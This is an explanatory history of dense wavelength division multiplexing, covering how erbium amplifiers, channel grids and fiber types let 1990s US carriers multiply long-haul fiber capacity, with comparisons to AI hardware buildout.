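# Dense Wavelength Division Multiplexing and the Sudden Multiplication of Fiber Capacity

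## What set the capacity of a fiber route before 1995?

Dense wavelength division multiplexing (DWDM) sends many signals down one optical fiber at once, each on its own wavelength of light. Long-distance telephone companies in the United States began adopting it seriously in 1996, and it let them multiply the capacity of fiber they had buried years before. Meanwhile, new companies laid several times more fiber, and by 2002 most of the country's long-distance capacity was unused. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because companies are now buying enormous amounts of computing hardware while better chips and algorithms keep increasing how much work each machine can do.

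DWDM arrived when fiber was running short. In 1995, several carriers (companies that own and run transmission networks) had nearly run out on their busiest routes, less than ten years after people in the industry had worried about having far too much.

### The parts of a route

A long-haul route is a cable path between cities. Before digging, the carrier needs a right of way, the legal permission to run a cable across a strip of land. Railroads and pipeline companies already hold long unbroken strips. *Fiber Deployment Update* (Kraushaar, 1996), a yearly survey for the Federal Communications Commission (the US telecommunications regulator), found that much of the long-distance fiber ran along railroads or through abandoned pipelines. Elsewhere, crews buried the cable in a trench, sometimes inside a protective pipe called a conduit.

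The cable contains fibers, which are hair-thin threads of glass. A typical long-distance cable held 12 to 36. At the end of 1995, the average route had about 26 fibers, with AT&T's routes averaging about 31 and Sprint's about 20. Most systems used fibers in pairs, one for each direction. Fiber mileage figures are easy to misread because a route has many fibers. Two cables of ten fibers each along the same 100 miles make 100 route miles but 2,000 fiber miles.

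At one end of a fiber route, terminal equipment turns an electrical signal into pulses of laser light, and at the other end a detector turns the pulses back into an electrical signal. The light fades along the way, so carriers put regenerators along the route, which convert the weakened pulses to an electrical signal, clean and retime it, and send it on as light from another laser. Ciena's *Form 10-K* (1997), the annual filing of a young company that made DWDM systems, gives the usual spacing between regenerators as 35 to 50 kilometers.

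Every fiber in use needed its own regenerator at every stop, and the numbers mounted quickly. Parmlind (1996), in *Broadband network increases transport capacity and reduces cost via dense WDM*, worked through a 360-kilometer route with eight working fibers and a regenerator site every 40 kilometers. That makes eight sites with eight regenerators at each, 64 in all. (Parmlind worked for the equipment maker Lucent and was counting regenerators in order to sell something that would replace most of them, but the arithmetic is sound.)

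Laying cable underground was still the expensive part. Ciena put the average cost of a new underground route at about $70,000 a mile, and Kraushaar's rule of thumb was $65,000 a mile for cable, construction and repeater sites, excluding electronics. At Ciena's figure, Parmlind's 360 kilometers would cost more than $15 million.

### Fibers, channels and line rate

A digital telephone call takes 64,000 bits per second. Carriers bundled 672 calls into a unit called a DS-3, about 45 million bits per second, and also sold capacity to large customers and to each other in DS-3s. The terminal then combined many DS-3s into a single, very fast stream of pulses by taking a few bits from each in turn. This is called time division multiplexing, and the speed of the resulting stream is the line rate.

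Line rates rose steadily. The systems of the late 1970s ran at 45 megabits (million bits) per second, and those of the mid-1980s at 405 or 565. By the start of the 1990s, a fiber in commercial service carried about 1 gigabit (billion bits) per second, according to Alferness in *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*. The next standard rate, 2.5 gigabits, could carry 48 DS-3s or about 32,000 calls. A few carriers were running the rate after that, 10 gigabits, by 1996, but it became common only late in the decade.

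However fast the stream, nearly every long-haul fiber carried just one. In the language of the later systems, it had one channel. The capacity of a route is therefore a product:

**route capacity = fibers × channels per fiber × line rate**

For Parmlind's route, that is 8 × 1 × 2.5, or 20 gigabits per second. If the fibers work in pairs, this total includes both directions.

Each factor costs a different amount to raise. Digging a trench and laying cable increases the number of fibers, and a few extra strands add little to the cost of a cable that a crew is already burying. Installing terminals and regenerators on idle fibers increases the number in use. Faster electronics raise the line rate without digging, but Ciena pointed out that terminals and regenerators of the period worked at only one bit rate, so a carrier had to replace all of them along the segment.

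For most of the 1980s, faster equipment was a good bargain. In *U.S. Long Distance Fiber Optic Networks*, a study for NASA, Blustain, Guenther and colleagues (1986) assumed that equipment for 1.7 gigabits per second would cost 3.5 times as much as equipment for 405 megabits per second and carry about 4.2 times the bits. The bargain was worse at 10 gigabits per second because of the way pulses spread in fiber. Different wavelengths move through glass at slightly different speeds, so pulses spread as they travel, and shorter pulses overlap sooner. Parmlind cited studies in which a 10-gigabit terminal was 16 times as sensitive to this spreading as a 2.5-gigabit one. Most of the fiber installed in the United States was of a type that made the problem worse.

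The middle factor, the number of wavelengths per fiber, stayed at one. Engineers had known for years how to put several wavelengths on a fiber, and AT&T had done it on its route through the Northeast. But Blustain and colleagues judged wavelength division multiplexing (WDM) a poor investment because line rates were rising faster than demand. Alferness explains that each wavelength needed its own regenerator at every site. Adding a second channel to a fiber therefore saved fiber but no electronics, and carriers had no need to save fiber while half the fibers in the cable lay idle. The economics changed once a single optical amplifier could strengthen all the channels together.

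### Potential capacity, lit capacity and traffic

A fiber is lit if it has working transmission equipment on it and dark if it does not. A route's lit capacity is what its installed equipment can carry. Its potential capacity is what it could carry if every fiber were lit and every channel filled with the equipment then on sale. Traffic is the bits that customers actually send, usually given as an average over a month.

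A 24-fiber cable has a potential capacity of 60 gigabits per second when the best equipment on sale puts one 2.5-gigabit channel on each fiber. If the carrier has lit six of the fibers, the lit capacity is 15 gigabits per second. Average traffic of 3 gigabits per second then uses 20 percent of the lit capacity, or 5 percent of the potential capacity. If a manufacturer introduces equipment that puts eight such channels on each fiber, the potential capacity rises to 480 gigabits per second and the same traffic uses less than 1 percent of it, although nothing on the route has changed.

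Potential capacity depends on the equipment available for sale as much as on the fiber in the ground. It is also well below the physical limit. *The Fiber-Optic Challenge of Information Infrastructures*, a paper from the mid-1990s, estimated that a single fiber had 25,000 gigahertz of usable bandwidth and that current practice used no more than one ten-thousandth of it. No equipment sold at the time came close to using the full bandwidth.

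The gaps were wide in real networks too. Kraushaar estimated that the long-distance fiber in place at the end of 1995 could carry about 36 million DS-3 miles (one DS-3 over one mile) if carriers ran every pair at 1.2 gigabits per second, by then an old line rate. By the same method, Sprint's fiber could carry about 6.5 million DS-3 miles. Sprint reported 1.8 million in use, or 28 percent, even though it had lit 77 percent of its fiber.

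Part of the difference arises because Kraushaar counted a fiber as lit if its equipment could provide even one telephone circuit. Another part is the spare capacity that carriers kept in case of cable cuts. They were rebuilding their networks as rings, which can send a signal the other way around within about 50 milliseconds of a cut. According to Ciena, many of these designs needed twice the fiber capacity because every working path had to have a spare. A ring with no room left for customers could therefore look half empty in a count of DS-3s.

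### From surplus to shortage

Most of the cables that ran short of capacity in 1995 were laid in a building race ten years earlier. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its regional telephone companies, and long-distance service became competitive. MCI, the most aggressive of the challengers, ordered 90,000 miles of fiber in 1983, the largest order to date, according to Hagley's *Fiber Optics*. *Satellites and Optical Fiber* reports that Lightnet, a joint venture of a railroad and a telephone company, planned that same year to lay fiber beside 5,000 miles of track, and that AT&T announced a $2 billion program in 1984 that included 21,000 miles of cable. By Kraushaar's totals, long-distance networks grew from 20,000 route miles at the end of 1985 to 71,500 three years later.

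Blustain and colleagues expected long-distance capacity to grow at least five- or sixfold by the end of the decade, but they forecast that traffic between local calling areas would rise by only about two-thirds from 1985 to 1990. They reported fears of a glut and asked whether anyone needed all this capacity, particularly with line rates still rising. Defenders of the new networks replied that more capacity would lower prices, which would lead to more calls. Mergers had begun by the end of 1985, and one planned national network, Fibertrak, had already failed.

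The race to build then ended roughly where the carriers had planned. *Fiber Optics Communication*, a 1988 Bell Labs overview, projected that long-distance carriers would have met their near-term goals for laying cable by 1988. Fiber sales slumped for a while once the networks were complete, according to Hecht's *Birth and Growth of the Fiber-Optic Communications Industry*, and planners thought the cables adequate for many years of normal growth. From 1988 to 1995 the carriers' total fiber mileage grew by roughly half, while Sprint's grew by 4 percent.

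Neither telephone growth nor the Internet easily explains what filled the cables. Telephone traffic was growing by about 10 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over seven years, and the move from a few hundred megabits to 2.5 gigabits per second per fiber could have absorbed that growth several times over. Hecht notes that fiber was also taking over calls from microwave towers and satellites. Internet traffic was growing fast but was still small. In the *Fiber Deployment Update* for the end of 1996, Kraushaar put it at very roughly 20,000 terabytes a year at most on American backbones, about a tenth of the volume of interstate telephone calls. Spread evenly over the year, that is 5 gigabits per second, which two 2.5-gigabit channels could carry.

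Sprint's figures suggest that the rings' backup paths, more than new customer demand, probably raised the share of its fiber that was lit. That share went from 56 percent at the end of 1994 to 77 percent a year later, while the company's DS-3 miles in use had risen by only 6 percent since 1992. Kraushaar warned that a jump like this can be a reporting error, and that backup routes raise the lit share. Sprint's DS-3 miles in use rose by 30 percent in 1996, and by then the company had lit four-fifths of its fiber.

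By 1997 the fiber shortage was widely discussed in the industry. *WDM technology enriches sales, networks, and investments* (Ryan, 1997) reported that Sprint and MCI were using close to 85 percent of their fibers on average, which meant nearly 100 percent on their major routes. Some large carriers could no longer sell a DS-3 line. WorldCom was badly short on the East Coast, though about 30 percent of its fiber nationwide was dark. Ryan was a market analyst for the optical industry, and Ciena and Lucent, which also described the shortage, sold equipment to relieve it. Kraushaar had no such commercial interest, and his survey for the regulator supports their account for Sprint, with a slightly lower figure of 80 percent. However, AT&T, the largest carrier, had lit only 53 percent of its fiber at the end of 1996. A carrier with spare fiber overall could still have full routes, as WorldCom did.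 The country as a whole had plenty of dark fiber, but it was in the wrong places or belonged to carriers that didn't need it.

A carrier with a full route could lay another cable, but that was slow and costly, and Ryan saw no sign that the major carriers wanted to do it. Digging beside a working cable also risks cutting it, as MIT Technology Review's *Wavelength Division Multiplexing* (1999) pointed out. The carrier could instead lease capacity from another company. IXC Communications, which rented capacity to other carriers, was spending about $600 million over two years on construction, and *Bandwidth needs spur fiber diversity* (Palumbo, 1996) quotes its chief operating officer attributing the expansion to demand from the four biggest carriers. The carrier could also move from 2.5 to 10 gigabits per second, but this would at most quadruple capacity and might not work well on its existing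 fiber.

The remaining choice was to raise the number of channels on each fiber. An average Sprint route had 20 fibers, 16 of them lit. Lighting the last four the old way, with one 2.5-gigabit channel each, would have added 10 gigabits per second. Putting eight such channels on one of those four would have added 20 and left three fibers dark.

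## How does one fiber carry many signals at once?

Putting eight channels on a single Sprint fiber requires eight lasers at slightly different wavelengths, a device that combines their light, and another at the far end that separates it. The light is infrared, with wavelengths near 1,550 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Beams of different wavelengths can pass through the same glass at the same time and come out almost unchanged, much as radio stations on different frequencies share the air. The small changes that do occur became expensive for some carriers.

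### From laser to receiver

On a route with 16 channels at 2.5 gigabits per second, each channel starts in a terminal of the kind carriers already owned. The terminal's laser is too loosely tuned to share a fiber with other channels, so a transponder converts its light to an electrical signal and uses that signal to control a second, precisely tuned laser. Carriers could therefore keep their existing terminals, which Ciena made a selling point.

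The second laser has to emit a single wavelength. Simple semiconductor lasers emit several at once, which would spill into neighboring channels. Better ones contain a grating that reinforces only one wavelength, and temperature control keeps it from drifting. A modulator then turns the steady beam into bits by passing the light for a one and blocking it for a zero. Switching the laser on and off would be simpler, but each switch briefly shifts its wavelength, which makes the pulses spread faster. According to Alferness, separate modulators proved essential above several gigabits per second.

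Next, the multiplexer combines the 16 beams in one fiber. At the far end, the demultiplexer separates them and sends each to its own receiver. The demultiplexer has to do all of the separating because each receiver's photodetector responds to any light in the band.

Ciena's filters for this job were Bragg gratings, which are patterns inside the fiber itself. Glass (1993), in *Fiber Optics*, describes how to make them. Two overlapping beams of ultraviolet light shine on the side of the fiber and form bright and dark stripes, and the bright stripes permanently change how the glass in the core bends light. Each stripe reflects a little of the passing signal. At one wavelength the reflections add up, so the grating turns back that channel and lets the others through. (Glass, who directed a research laboratory at AT&T Bell Labs, added that nobody yet understood in detail why ultraviolet light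 changes the glass.)

A second fiber usually carries the 16 channels going the other way. Some designs put both directions on one fiber and give each its own part of the band, which saves a fiber but leaves fewer channels each way. Traffic for a town in the middle of the route can leave through an add/drop multiplexer, which takes some channels off the fiber and puts new ones in their place. Ciena's multiplexer could replace up to four of the 16 channels.

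### Why one amplifier could replace many regenerators

Laboratories had working WDM systems by 1980, but the regenerators between the two ends were a problem. Each one begins with a photodetector, which produces a useless mixture if it receives 16 channels together. Each site would therefore have needed a demultiplexer, 16 regenerators and a multiplexer for each direction, which Glass called "an expensive solution."

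An optical amplifier strengthens the light without detecting it. The standard kind is a length of fiber with a small amount of the element erbium in its core, less than 0.1 percent. It works in four steps:

1. A small semiconductor laser, the pump, sends light at 980 or 1,480 nanometers into the erbium fiber along with the signal.
2. The erbium ions absorb the pump light and rise to a higher energy level. With a 980-nanometer pump, they quickly drop to a level slightly lower down and stay there for several thousandths of a second.
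3. When signal light near 1,550 nanometers passes an excited ion, it triggers the ion to release its energy as more light, with the same wavelength and direction as the signal.
4. The added light triggers other ions further along, and the signal grows as it travels.

Glass reports that amplifiers can achieve gains of more than a thousandfold from about 50 milliwatts of pump power. At these wavelengths, good fiber loses about 5 percent of the light per kilometer, according to Desurvire's *The Golden Age of Optical Fiber Amplifiers* (1994). After 100 kilometers, about 0.6 percent remains, so the amplifier has to multiply it by only about 170.

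Two properties of erbium make the amplifier suitable for many channels. The first is that it amplifies a wide band of wavelengths. Each ion sits in slightly different surroundings in the disordered glass and so amplifies slightly different wavelengths, and together the ions cover a continuous range of about 30 nanometers. Fiber happens to lose the least light in this range.

The second is that erbium responds slowly. If the gain rose and fell with every pulse, a burst of ones in one channel would weaken the others. An erbium ion stays excited for 5 to 10 milliseconds, according to Digonnet in *Erbium-Doped Fiber Amplifier*. At 2.5 gigabits per second, more than 12 million bits pass in 5 milliseconds, so the ions respond only to the average power. Semiconductor amplifiers react much faster, so their channels disturb one another.

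In 1964, Charles Koester and Elias Snitzer amplified light in a glass fiber containing neodymium and coiled around a flashlamp. The device was bulky, and it worked at the wrong wavelength for long-distance fiber. David Payne's group at the University of Southampton reported the first erbium-doped fiber amplifier in 1987, and a Bell Labs group that included Desurvire followed the same year.

Both groups used laboratory lasers as pumps, but carriers needed something small and reliable. As Digonnet recounts, researchers first tried the cheap 800-nanometer lasers found in consumer electronics, but excited erbium absorbs light at that wavelength, which wastes pump power. In 1989 a Japanese laboratory amplified a signal about eighteenfold with a 1,480-nanometer semiconductor laser and only 16 milliwatts of absorbed power. Pumps at 980 nanometers later proved more efficient and less noisy. The first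 commercial amplifier appeared in 1992, five years after the Southampton result.

### Counting the equipment on a 600-kilometer route

The saving is clearest on a 600-kilometer route, the longest Ciena's first system could cover without regeneration. With 16 channels in each direction, the route carries 32 one-way signals.

With regenerators every 50 kilometers, the longest spacing in Ciena's range, the route has 12 stretches of fiber and 11 sites between them. At 35 kilometers, the shortest spacing, it has 17 sites. Each site needs 32 regenerators, so the route needs between 352 and 544.

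Ciena's amplifiers could be up to 120 kilometers apart, so the route needs four sites. Each site needs two amplifiers, one per fiber, for a total of eight. Lightwave's *Evolving fiber designs spur metro and long-haul applications*, written mainly by staff of the fiber maker Corning, gives a more conservative spacing of 80 to 100 kilometers. At 80 kilometers, the route needs seven sites and 14 amplifiers.

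| Design for 16 channels each way over 600 km | Fibers | Sites along the way | Equipment at those sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel per fiber, with regenerators | 32 | 11 to 17 | 352 to 544 regenerators |
| 16 channels per fiber, with regenerators | 2 | 11 to 17 | 352 to 544 regenerators, plus multiplexers and demultiplexers |
| 16 channels per fiber, with amplifiers | 2 | 4 to 7 | 8 to 14 amplifiers |

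The middle row is WDM as it stood before the amplifier. It saves 30 fibers and not one regenerator.

The cost of adding a channel changed even more than the total cost. Each additional two-way channel needs another 22 to 34 regenerators along a route that uses them, but on a route with amplifiers it needs new equipment only at the two ends, until all 16 channels are in use. The carrier pays for the amplifiers when it installs the first channel, and each later channel shares them.

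This comparison slightly overstates DWDM's advantage, because a carrier could also have used a higher line rate. Four channels at 10 gigabits per second carry as much as 16 at 2.5, and they would need only 88 to 136 regenerators at the same spacing. Melle (1996), in *Optical amplifier systems point to high-capacity, all-optical network applications*, expected an eight-channel system to cost half as much as two 10-gigabit systems with the same total capacity. Melle worked for Pirelli, which sold amplifiers, and was describing products planned for later that year. Still, it is plausible that DWDM was cheaper, because the amplifiers replaced many regenerators and most installed fiber was poorly suited to 10 gigabits per second.

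The other alternative is to lay new cable. At Ciena's average cost for new underground routes, 600 kilometers of 24-fiber cable would cost about $26 million, or roughly $1.1 million per fiber. That is in the same range as a typical DWDM system, for which Ciena charged between $500,000 and $2 million, not counting the carrier's own terminals. But the carrier had to pay for all of the new cable before selling any capacity. In *DWDM heralds the emerging multiwave optical layer*, Alexander and Berthold (1997) argued that carriers unsure about future demand could put off laying cable and still be ready for growth, because the cost of DWDM rises with the number of wavelengths in service. Both worked for Ciena, but the point holds for any modular system.

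Even with amplifiers, Ciena's first system needed regenerators on routes longer than 600 kilometers, one for every channel wherever two 600-kilometer segments met. Segments were limited to that length because pulses degrade as they travel in ways an amplifier cannot repair.

### How many channels fit?

The number of channels depends on how wide a band the amplifier covers and how far apart the channels are. Engineers measure both in frequency, which is the speed of light divided by the wavelength. The standard erbium band runs from 1,530 to 1,565 nanometers. Those wavelengths correspond to about 195.9 and 191.6 terahertz (trillion cycles per second), so the band is about 4.4 terahertz wide.

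Lasers, filters and amplifiers from different factories have to be built for the same channels. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for telecommunications, therefore publishes a grid of channel frequencies. The grid starts from 193.1 terahertz and continues in regular steps above and below it. The usual step in the late 1990s was 100 gigahertz, or about 0.8 nanometers of wavelength.

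**capacity per fiber = (width of the band ÷ channel spacing) × line rate**

At 100-gigahertz spacing, the band holds about 44 channels, which together carry 110 gigabits per second if each runs at 2.5 gigabits per second, or 440 if each runs at 10. Halving the spacing to 50 gigahertz doubles the number of channels to about 88 and the totals to 220 and 880 gigabits per second. The highest total is 352 times what the same fiber carried with a single 2.5-gigabit channel. In a 24-fiber cable, potential capacity would rise from 60 gigabits per second to more than 21,000.

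Real systems reached these numbers only in stages. Early amplifiers covered a narrower band, which Glass puts at 1,530 to 1,560 nanometers, enough for about 38 channels at 100-gigahertz spacing. Amplifiers also strengthen some wavelengths more than others, and the differences compound. A channel that gets 10 percent less gain than its neighbors at each of five amplifiers arrives with only 59 percent of their power. Hecht explains that engineers had to even out the gain across the band. Melle mentions amplifiers with gain flat enough for eight channels.

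Channel spacing and line rate also depend on each other, because a faster stream of pulses takes up a wider range of frequencies. A simple 10-gigabit signal takes up roughly 20 gigahertz, which fits easily into a 50-gigahertz slot, but a 40-gigabit signal of the same kind is too wide.

### What damages the signal

Unlike a regenerator, which sends out a fresh pulse, an amplifier strengthens the existing pulse along with any noise and distortion it has picked up. This drawback of removing the electronics limits how far an upgrade can go.

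Some of the noise comes from the amplifiers. Excited erbium ions occasionally release light without a signal to trigger them, and the rest of the amplifier strengthens this stray light too. Every later amplifier strengthens it again and adds more of its own. Five similar amplifiers in a row add about five times as much noise as one. More signal power would help the signal stand out from the noise, but too much power distorts the signal.

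Dispersion, the spreading of pulses because different wavelengths travel at different speeds, was a larger obstacle on old cables. Most of the fiber in North America and Europe was standard single-mode fiber, which manufacturers had designed for light at 1,310 nanometers, where its dispersion is zero. Erbium amplifiers work near 1,550 nanometers, where two pulses whose wavelengths differ by one nanometer drift about 17 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) apart in every kilometer.

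The dispersion a signal can tolerate falls with the square of the line rate. A signal four times as fast has bits a quarter as long, and its shorter pulses span a range of wavelengths four times as wide. It can therefore tolerate only a sixteenth as much dispersion, the factor of 16 that Parmlind cited. The Corning staff writing in Lightwave gave 10,000 picoseconds per nanometer as an example of what a 2.5-gigabit receiver can tolerate. A signal accumulates that much in about 590 kilometers of standard fiber. At 10 gigabits per second, the limit falls to about 37 kilometers.

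Estimates of that second limit vary. Ryan (2001), in *ITU G.655 adopts higher dispersion for DWDM*, gives 80 kilometers. (This Ryan, a fiber product manager at the equipment maker Alcatel, is not the market analyst who described the fiber shortage.) Even 80 kilometers is far less than the distance between large cities, so a carrier with standard fiber could add 2.5-gigabit channels with little trouble but needed a further fix for 10-gigabit channels.

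Engineers undid the spreading with a special fiber in which the wavelengths that travel fastest in ordinary fiber travel slowest. In 1993, Glass reported that manufacturers were already selling fiber with about five times the dispersion of ordinary fiber and the opposite sign. A 20-kilometer spool of it cancels the dispersion of a 100-kilometer stretch of ordinary fiber and can sit at an amplifier site. Able (1998) writes in *Optical-fiber designs evolve* that the technique let standard fiber carry 10-gigabit signals for hundreds of kilometers. But the spools cost money and weaken the signal, so the amplifiers must provide more gain, which adds noise. After 2000, receivers with fast digital processors began to correct the dispersion by calculation, and Li explains in *Terabit-per-Second Fiber Optical Communication Becomes Practical* that this made the special fiber unnecessary.

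The remaining problem, four-wave mixing, appears only when several channels share a fiber. Strong light slightly changes the speed of light in the glass, so the channels affect one another. Three channels can combine to create light at a new frequency, equal to the sum of two of their frequencies minus the third. The grid's even spacing is convenient, but it also makes this light land on grid positions, where it interferes with any channel already there. For example, if a fiber has channels at 193.1, 193.2 and 193.3 terahertz, adding the last two and subtracting the first gives 193.4, the next position on the grid. Adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives 193.2, which is already in use.

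According to Able, N channels produce (N³ − N²) / 2 of these combinations. Three channels produce 9, eight produce 224, and 32 produce 15,872. Uneven spacing can keep the new light away from the real channels, but a workable arrangement is hard to find for 32 channels.

### Why some fiber was easier to upgrade

Dispersion affects how strong the unwanted light becomes. This light forms all along the fiber, and it keeps adding up if the channels travel at the same speed. When dispersion makes the channels travel at different speeds, they soon drift out of phase, and the light formed in one stretch largely cancels the light from another. DWDM therefore needs some dispersion, even though dispersion harms the signal in each channel.

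This was a problem for carriers that had bought dispersion-shifted fiber. Corning introduced it in 1985, with the zero-dispersion point moved from 1,310 to about 1,550 nanometers, where fiber loses the least light. This is ideal for one fast channel, and it looked even better when amplifiers for the same wavelength arrived. But with several channels, it creates almost perfect conditions for four-wave mixing. Ryan recalls that vendors and carriers had trouble getting the first commercial DWDM systems to work on this fiber in the mid-1990s. They could use fewer channels, reduce the power or put regenerators closer together, but each option gave up some of DWDM's expected benefits.

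Manufacturers responded with a compromise, non-zero dispersion-shifted fiber, which has slight dispersion across the erbium band. Lucent began making its version, TrueWave, in 1993, according to Lightwave's *Nonzero-dispersion-shifted fiber*, and the ITU adopted a standard for this type of fiber in 1996. Able cites an experiment that sent eight 10-gigabit channels over 360 kilometers of it without compensation. Corning then enlarged the light-carrying area of the core, which lowers the light's intensity and so weakens the mixing.

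| Fiber type | Dispersion near 1,550 nm (ps per nm per km) | One 10-gigabit channel | Many channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard single-mode, from 1983 | About 17 | Needs compensation after tens of kilometers | Little four-wave mixing |
| Dispersion-shifted, from 1985 | About 0 | Travels far without compensation | Severe four-wave mixing |
| Non-zero dispersion-shifted, 1996 standard | A few, at most 6 | Can travel hundreds of kilometers without compensation | Suits 100-gigahertz spacing, less good at 50 |
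| Non-zero dispersion-shifted, 2000 revision | About 8 | Travels about 200 kilometers without compensation | Suits 50-gigahertz spacing and closer |

The last two rows show how quickly the best choice could change. Channels that are closer together stay in step longer, so they need more dispersion to pull them out of step. Fiber that suited 44 channels could cause trouble with 88, and the ITU revised its standard in October 2000, only four years after adopting it. Ryan claimed that the newer type could carry 160 channels in the standard erbium band, against about 80 for the older one. To add the other 80, a carrier with the older type needed a second set of amplifiers for longer wavelengths, which Ryan estimated would nearly double the total cost. Alcatel was selling the newer fiber, so Ryan's figures are probably close to the best case for it.

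Carriers that bought fiber had less reason than the companies selling it to see the old kind as obsolete. Sprint's cables contained mainly standard single-mode fiber. Demarest, Richards and colleagues (2002) report that Sprint preferred very dense WDM because it was compatible with those cables, in a University of Kansas and Sprint paper on whether such fiber could meet future long-haul demand. Standard fiber predated dispersion-shifted fiber, but its high dispersion at 1,550 nanometers, a defect for a single fast channel, kept dozens of slower channels from interfering with one another.

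## How fast did capacity per fiber grow, and where does it end?

By about 2000, a carrier could buy a system that put 80 channels of 10 gigabits per second on one fiber, 80 times the capacity of the four-channel systems AT&T had bought in late 1995. Growth slowed sharply after 2001, and by the mid-2020s the equipment on sale came close to filling the band that standard erbium amplifiers cover. By then, companies building AI data centers were paying for new cable.

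### From four channels to eighty

Ryan, the analyst who described the fiber shortage, says Lucent supplied AT&T's four-channel systems. But Alferness writes in *Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990* that the first commercial long-haul systems had eight channels. Sprint had eight-channel equipment in service by mid-1996, so the two accounts are only months apart.

MCI also chose four channels, for a route between Washington and Richmond, Virginia, that it expected to upgrade in the third quarter of 1996. Harrison's *Quad-WDM technology hikes MCI's network capacity* describes two channels traveling one way, at 1,533 and 1,541 nanometers, and two returning on the same fiber, at 1,549 and 1,557. Harrison gives the new capacity as 10 gigabits per second, or 64,500 simultaneous transmissions. The 10 gigabits must be the total for both directions, because one 2.5-gigabit channel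 each way carries about 32,000 calls, so two each way can carry the 64,500. This is still a fourfold gain per fiber, because each direction previously needed its own fiber.

| Date | System | Channels × line rate (Gb/s) | Capacity per fiber (Gb/s) | Status at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1995 | Lucent, for AT&T | 4 × 2.5 | 10 | Bought |
| Mid-1996 | Ciena MultiWave 1600, for Sprint | 16 × 2.5 | 40 | Installed on one 200-mile route |
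| Third quarter of 1996 | MCI, Washington to Richmond | 4 × 2.5 | 10 | Planned |
| Early 1998 | Ciena MultiWave 4000 | 40 × 2.5 | 100 | Bought by Sprint, about to ship |
| Early 1998 | Pirelli WaveMux 6400 | 64 × 2.5 or 16 × 10 | 160 | Half-size version on sale |
| Early 1998 | Lucent WaveStar OLS 400G | Mix of 2.5 and 10 | 400 | Announced only |
| About 2000 | Largest systems | 80 × 10 | 800 | On sale |

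Other carriers soon followed. WorldCom bought Ciena's equipment late in 1996, and early in 1997 MCI began using Pirelli's equipment with Hitachi's 10-gigabit terminals, which raised both the number of channels and the line rate. Ryan put the four main suppliers' 1996 sales at more than $350 million, seven times the 1995 figure. That total includes IBM, whose ten-channel system served short links across a town or campus.

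In early 1998 the largest announced system had four times the capacity of the one closest to delivery. Murphy (1998), in *Big guns roll onto dwdm battlefield*, reported that Lucent planned to start selling its 400-gigabit system only in the fourth quarter of the following year, about when AT&T would test it. Pirelli was ready to take orders for its 32-channel system but not yet for the 64-channel version. Ciena, whose system was the smallest of the three, expected to ship within months. Mathew Steinberg, an analyst at the firm Ryan had co-founded, told Murphy that manufacturers sometimes announce products early to get ahead of a competitor.

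### What Sprint installed in 1996

Sprint gave WDM contracts to Pirelli and Ciena in 1996. Ciena's *40-Channel DWDM System Delivering 100 Gb/s of Capacity* announced the Ciena deal, and in it Sprint promised to increase the capacity of its nationwide network by "a stunning 1,600 percent."

Sprint's installation was much smaller. The company had put the equipment on one 200-mile route in the Midwest and was adding it on other important routes. Lightwave's *WDM technology* (1996), a news item from that August, describes a "40-channel, 100-Gbit/sec-capacity terminal" capable of transmitting 16 channels. With 16 channels per fiber, each running at up to 2.4 gigabits per second, a full fiber carried about 40 gigabits per second, well under half the figure in the headline.

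The percentage was also slightly wrong, because 16 times the capacity is an increase of 1,500 percent. Applying it to the whole network was a much bigger exaggeration. Marty Kaplan, Sprint's chief technology officer, spoke more carefully of a sixteenfold increase on "various routes." Even on those routes, the gain was sixteenfold only on a fiber that had carried a single channel, and only once Sprint had bought lasers and receivers for all 16. Sprint already had four- and eight-channel equipment in service, and the new system only doubled the capacity of a fiber with eight channels.

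With Ciena's equipment, one fiber could carry as much as all 16 lit fibers on an average Sprint route if each of those carried one 2.5-gigabit channel. Sprint needed the extra capacity because it was building four-fiber backup rings and expected to have every customer on them by the end of 1998.

The 40 channels arrived about a year and a half later, in February 1998, when Ciena introduced the MultiWave 4000. The system had a capacity of 100 gigabits per second, and Sprint bought it.

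### How quickly did capacity double?

According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, capacity per fiber grew from 2.5 to 100 gigabits per second between 1996 and 2000. That is a 40-fold increase, or an average of one doubling every nine months.

The arithmetic is right, but neither figure matches the best equipment of its year. Sprint had a 40-gigabit system in 1996, and Ciena was already selling a 100-gigabit one in 1998. The largest systems grew from 40 gigabits in 1996 to 800 in 2000, a factor of 20, or a doubling every 11 months. In a review of fiber's first 50 years, the optical engineer Winzer gives nearly the same rate, with commercial systems doubling their capacity every year for about five years. The Richmond figures better describe a carrier that went from one channel to a mid-range system. A large part of that carrier's gain came from the first step, from one channel to several,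 which could happen only once.

Laboratory results were far ahead of anything on sale. In 1996, three groups reported experiments at about 1 terabit (trillion bits) per second, 25 times what Sprint's new system could carry. In 2001, two groups passed 10 terabits per second, one of them using 273 channels of 40 gigabits per second each. *Fiber-optic Communications* (정, 2018) cites all five experiments. *Space Division Multiplexing in Optical Fibres* (Richardson, Fini and Nelson, 2013) plots the best result presented each year at the main American conference and finds a tenfold rise about every four years, or a doubling about every 14 months. These records are a good guide to what the physics allows.

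### Why progress slowed after 2001

After the boom, carriers had little reason to buy a better system because the ones they owned were mostly empty. The next planned step was a line rate of 40 gigabits per second, which would quadruple the capacity of each 10-gigabit channel. Lightwave's *Will dispersion kill next-generation 40-Gbit/sec systems?* points out that a carrier using 20 channels could get the same gain more easily by lighting 60 more. It could add them one at a time as customers appeared, with equipment its engineers already understood. The 40-gigabit signal was also more sensitive to dispersion and too wide for a 50-gigahertz slot, and carriers were cutting their long-haul construction budgets.

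The collapse of the equipment market also reduced investment in research. *Scaling Optical Communications for the Next Decade and Beyond*, a 2010 Bell Labs paper, attributes this mainly to the enormous capacity that WDM had already provided. Systems from the early 2000s had capacities comparable to the traffic of the whole network and took most of the decade to fill.

As a result, products fell further behind the laboratory. The 800-gigabit systems of 2000 came four years after the 1-terabit experiments, but products close to the 10-terabit experiments didn't arrive until about 2010, nine years after those experiments. Laboratory records also grew more slowly. *Why compensating fibre nonlinearity will never meet capacity demands* (Lavery, Maher and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2012 experiment at 102 terabits per second, so the step from 10 to 100 terabits took 11 years instead of four.

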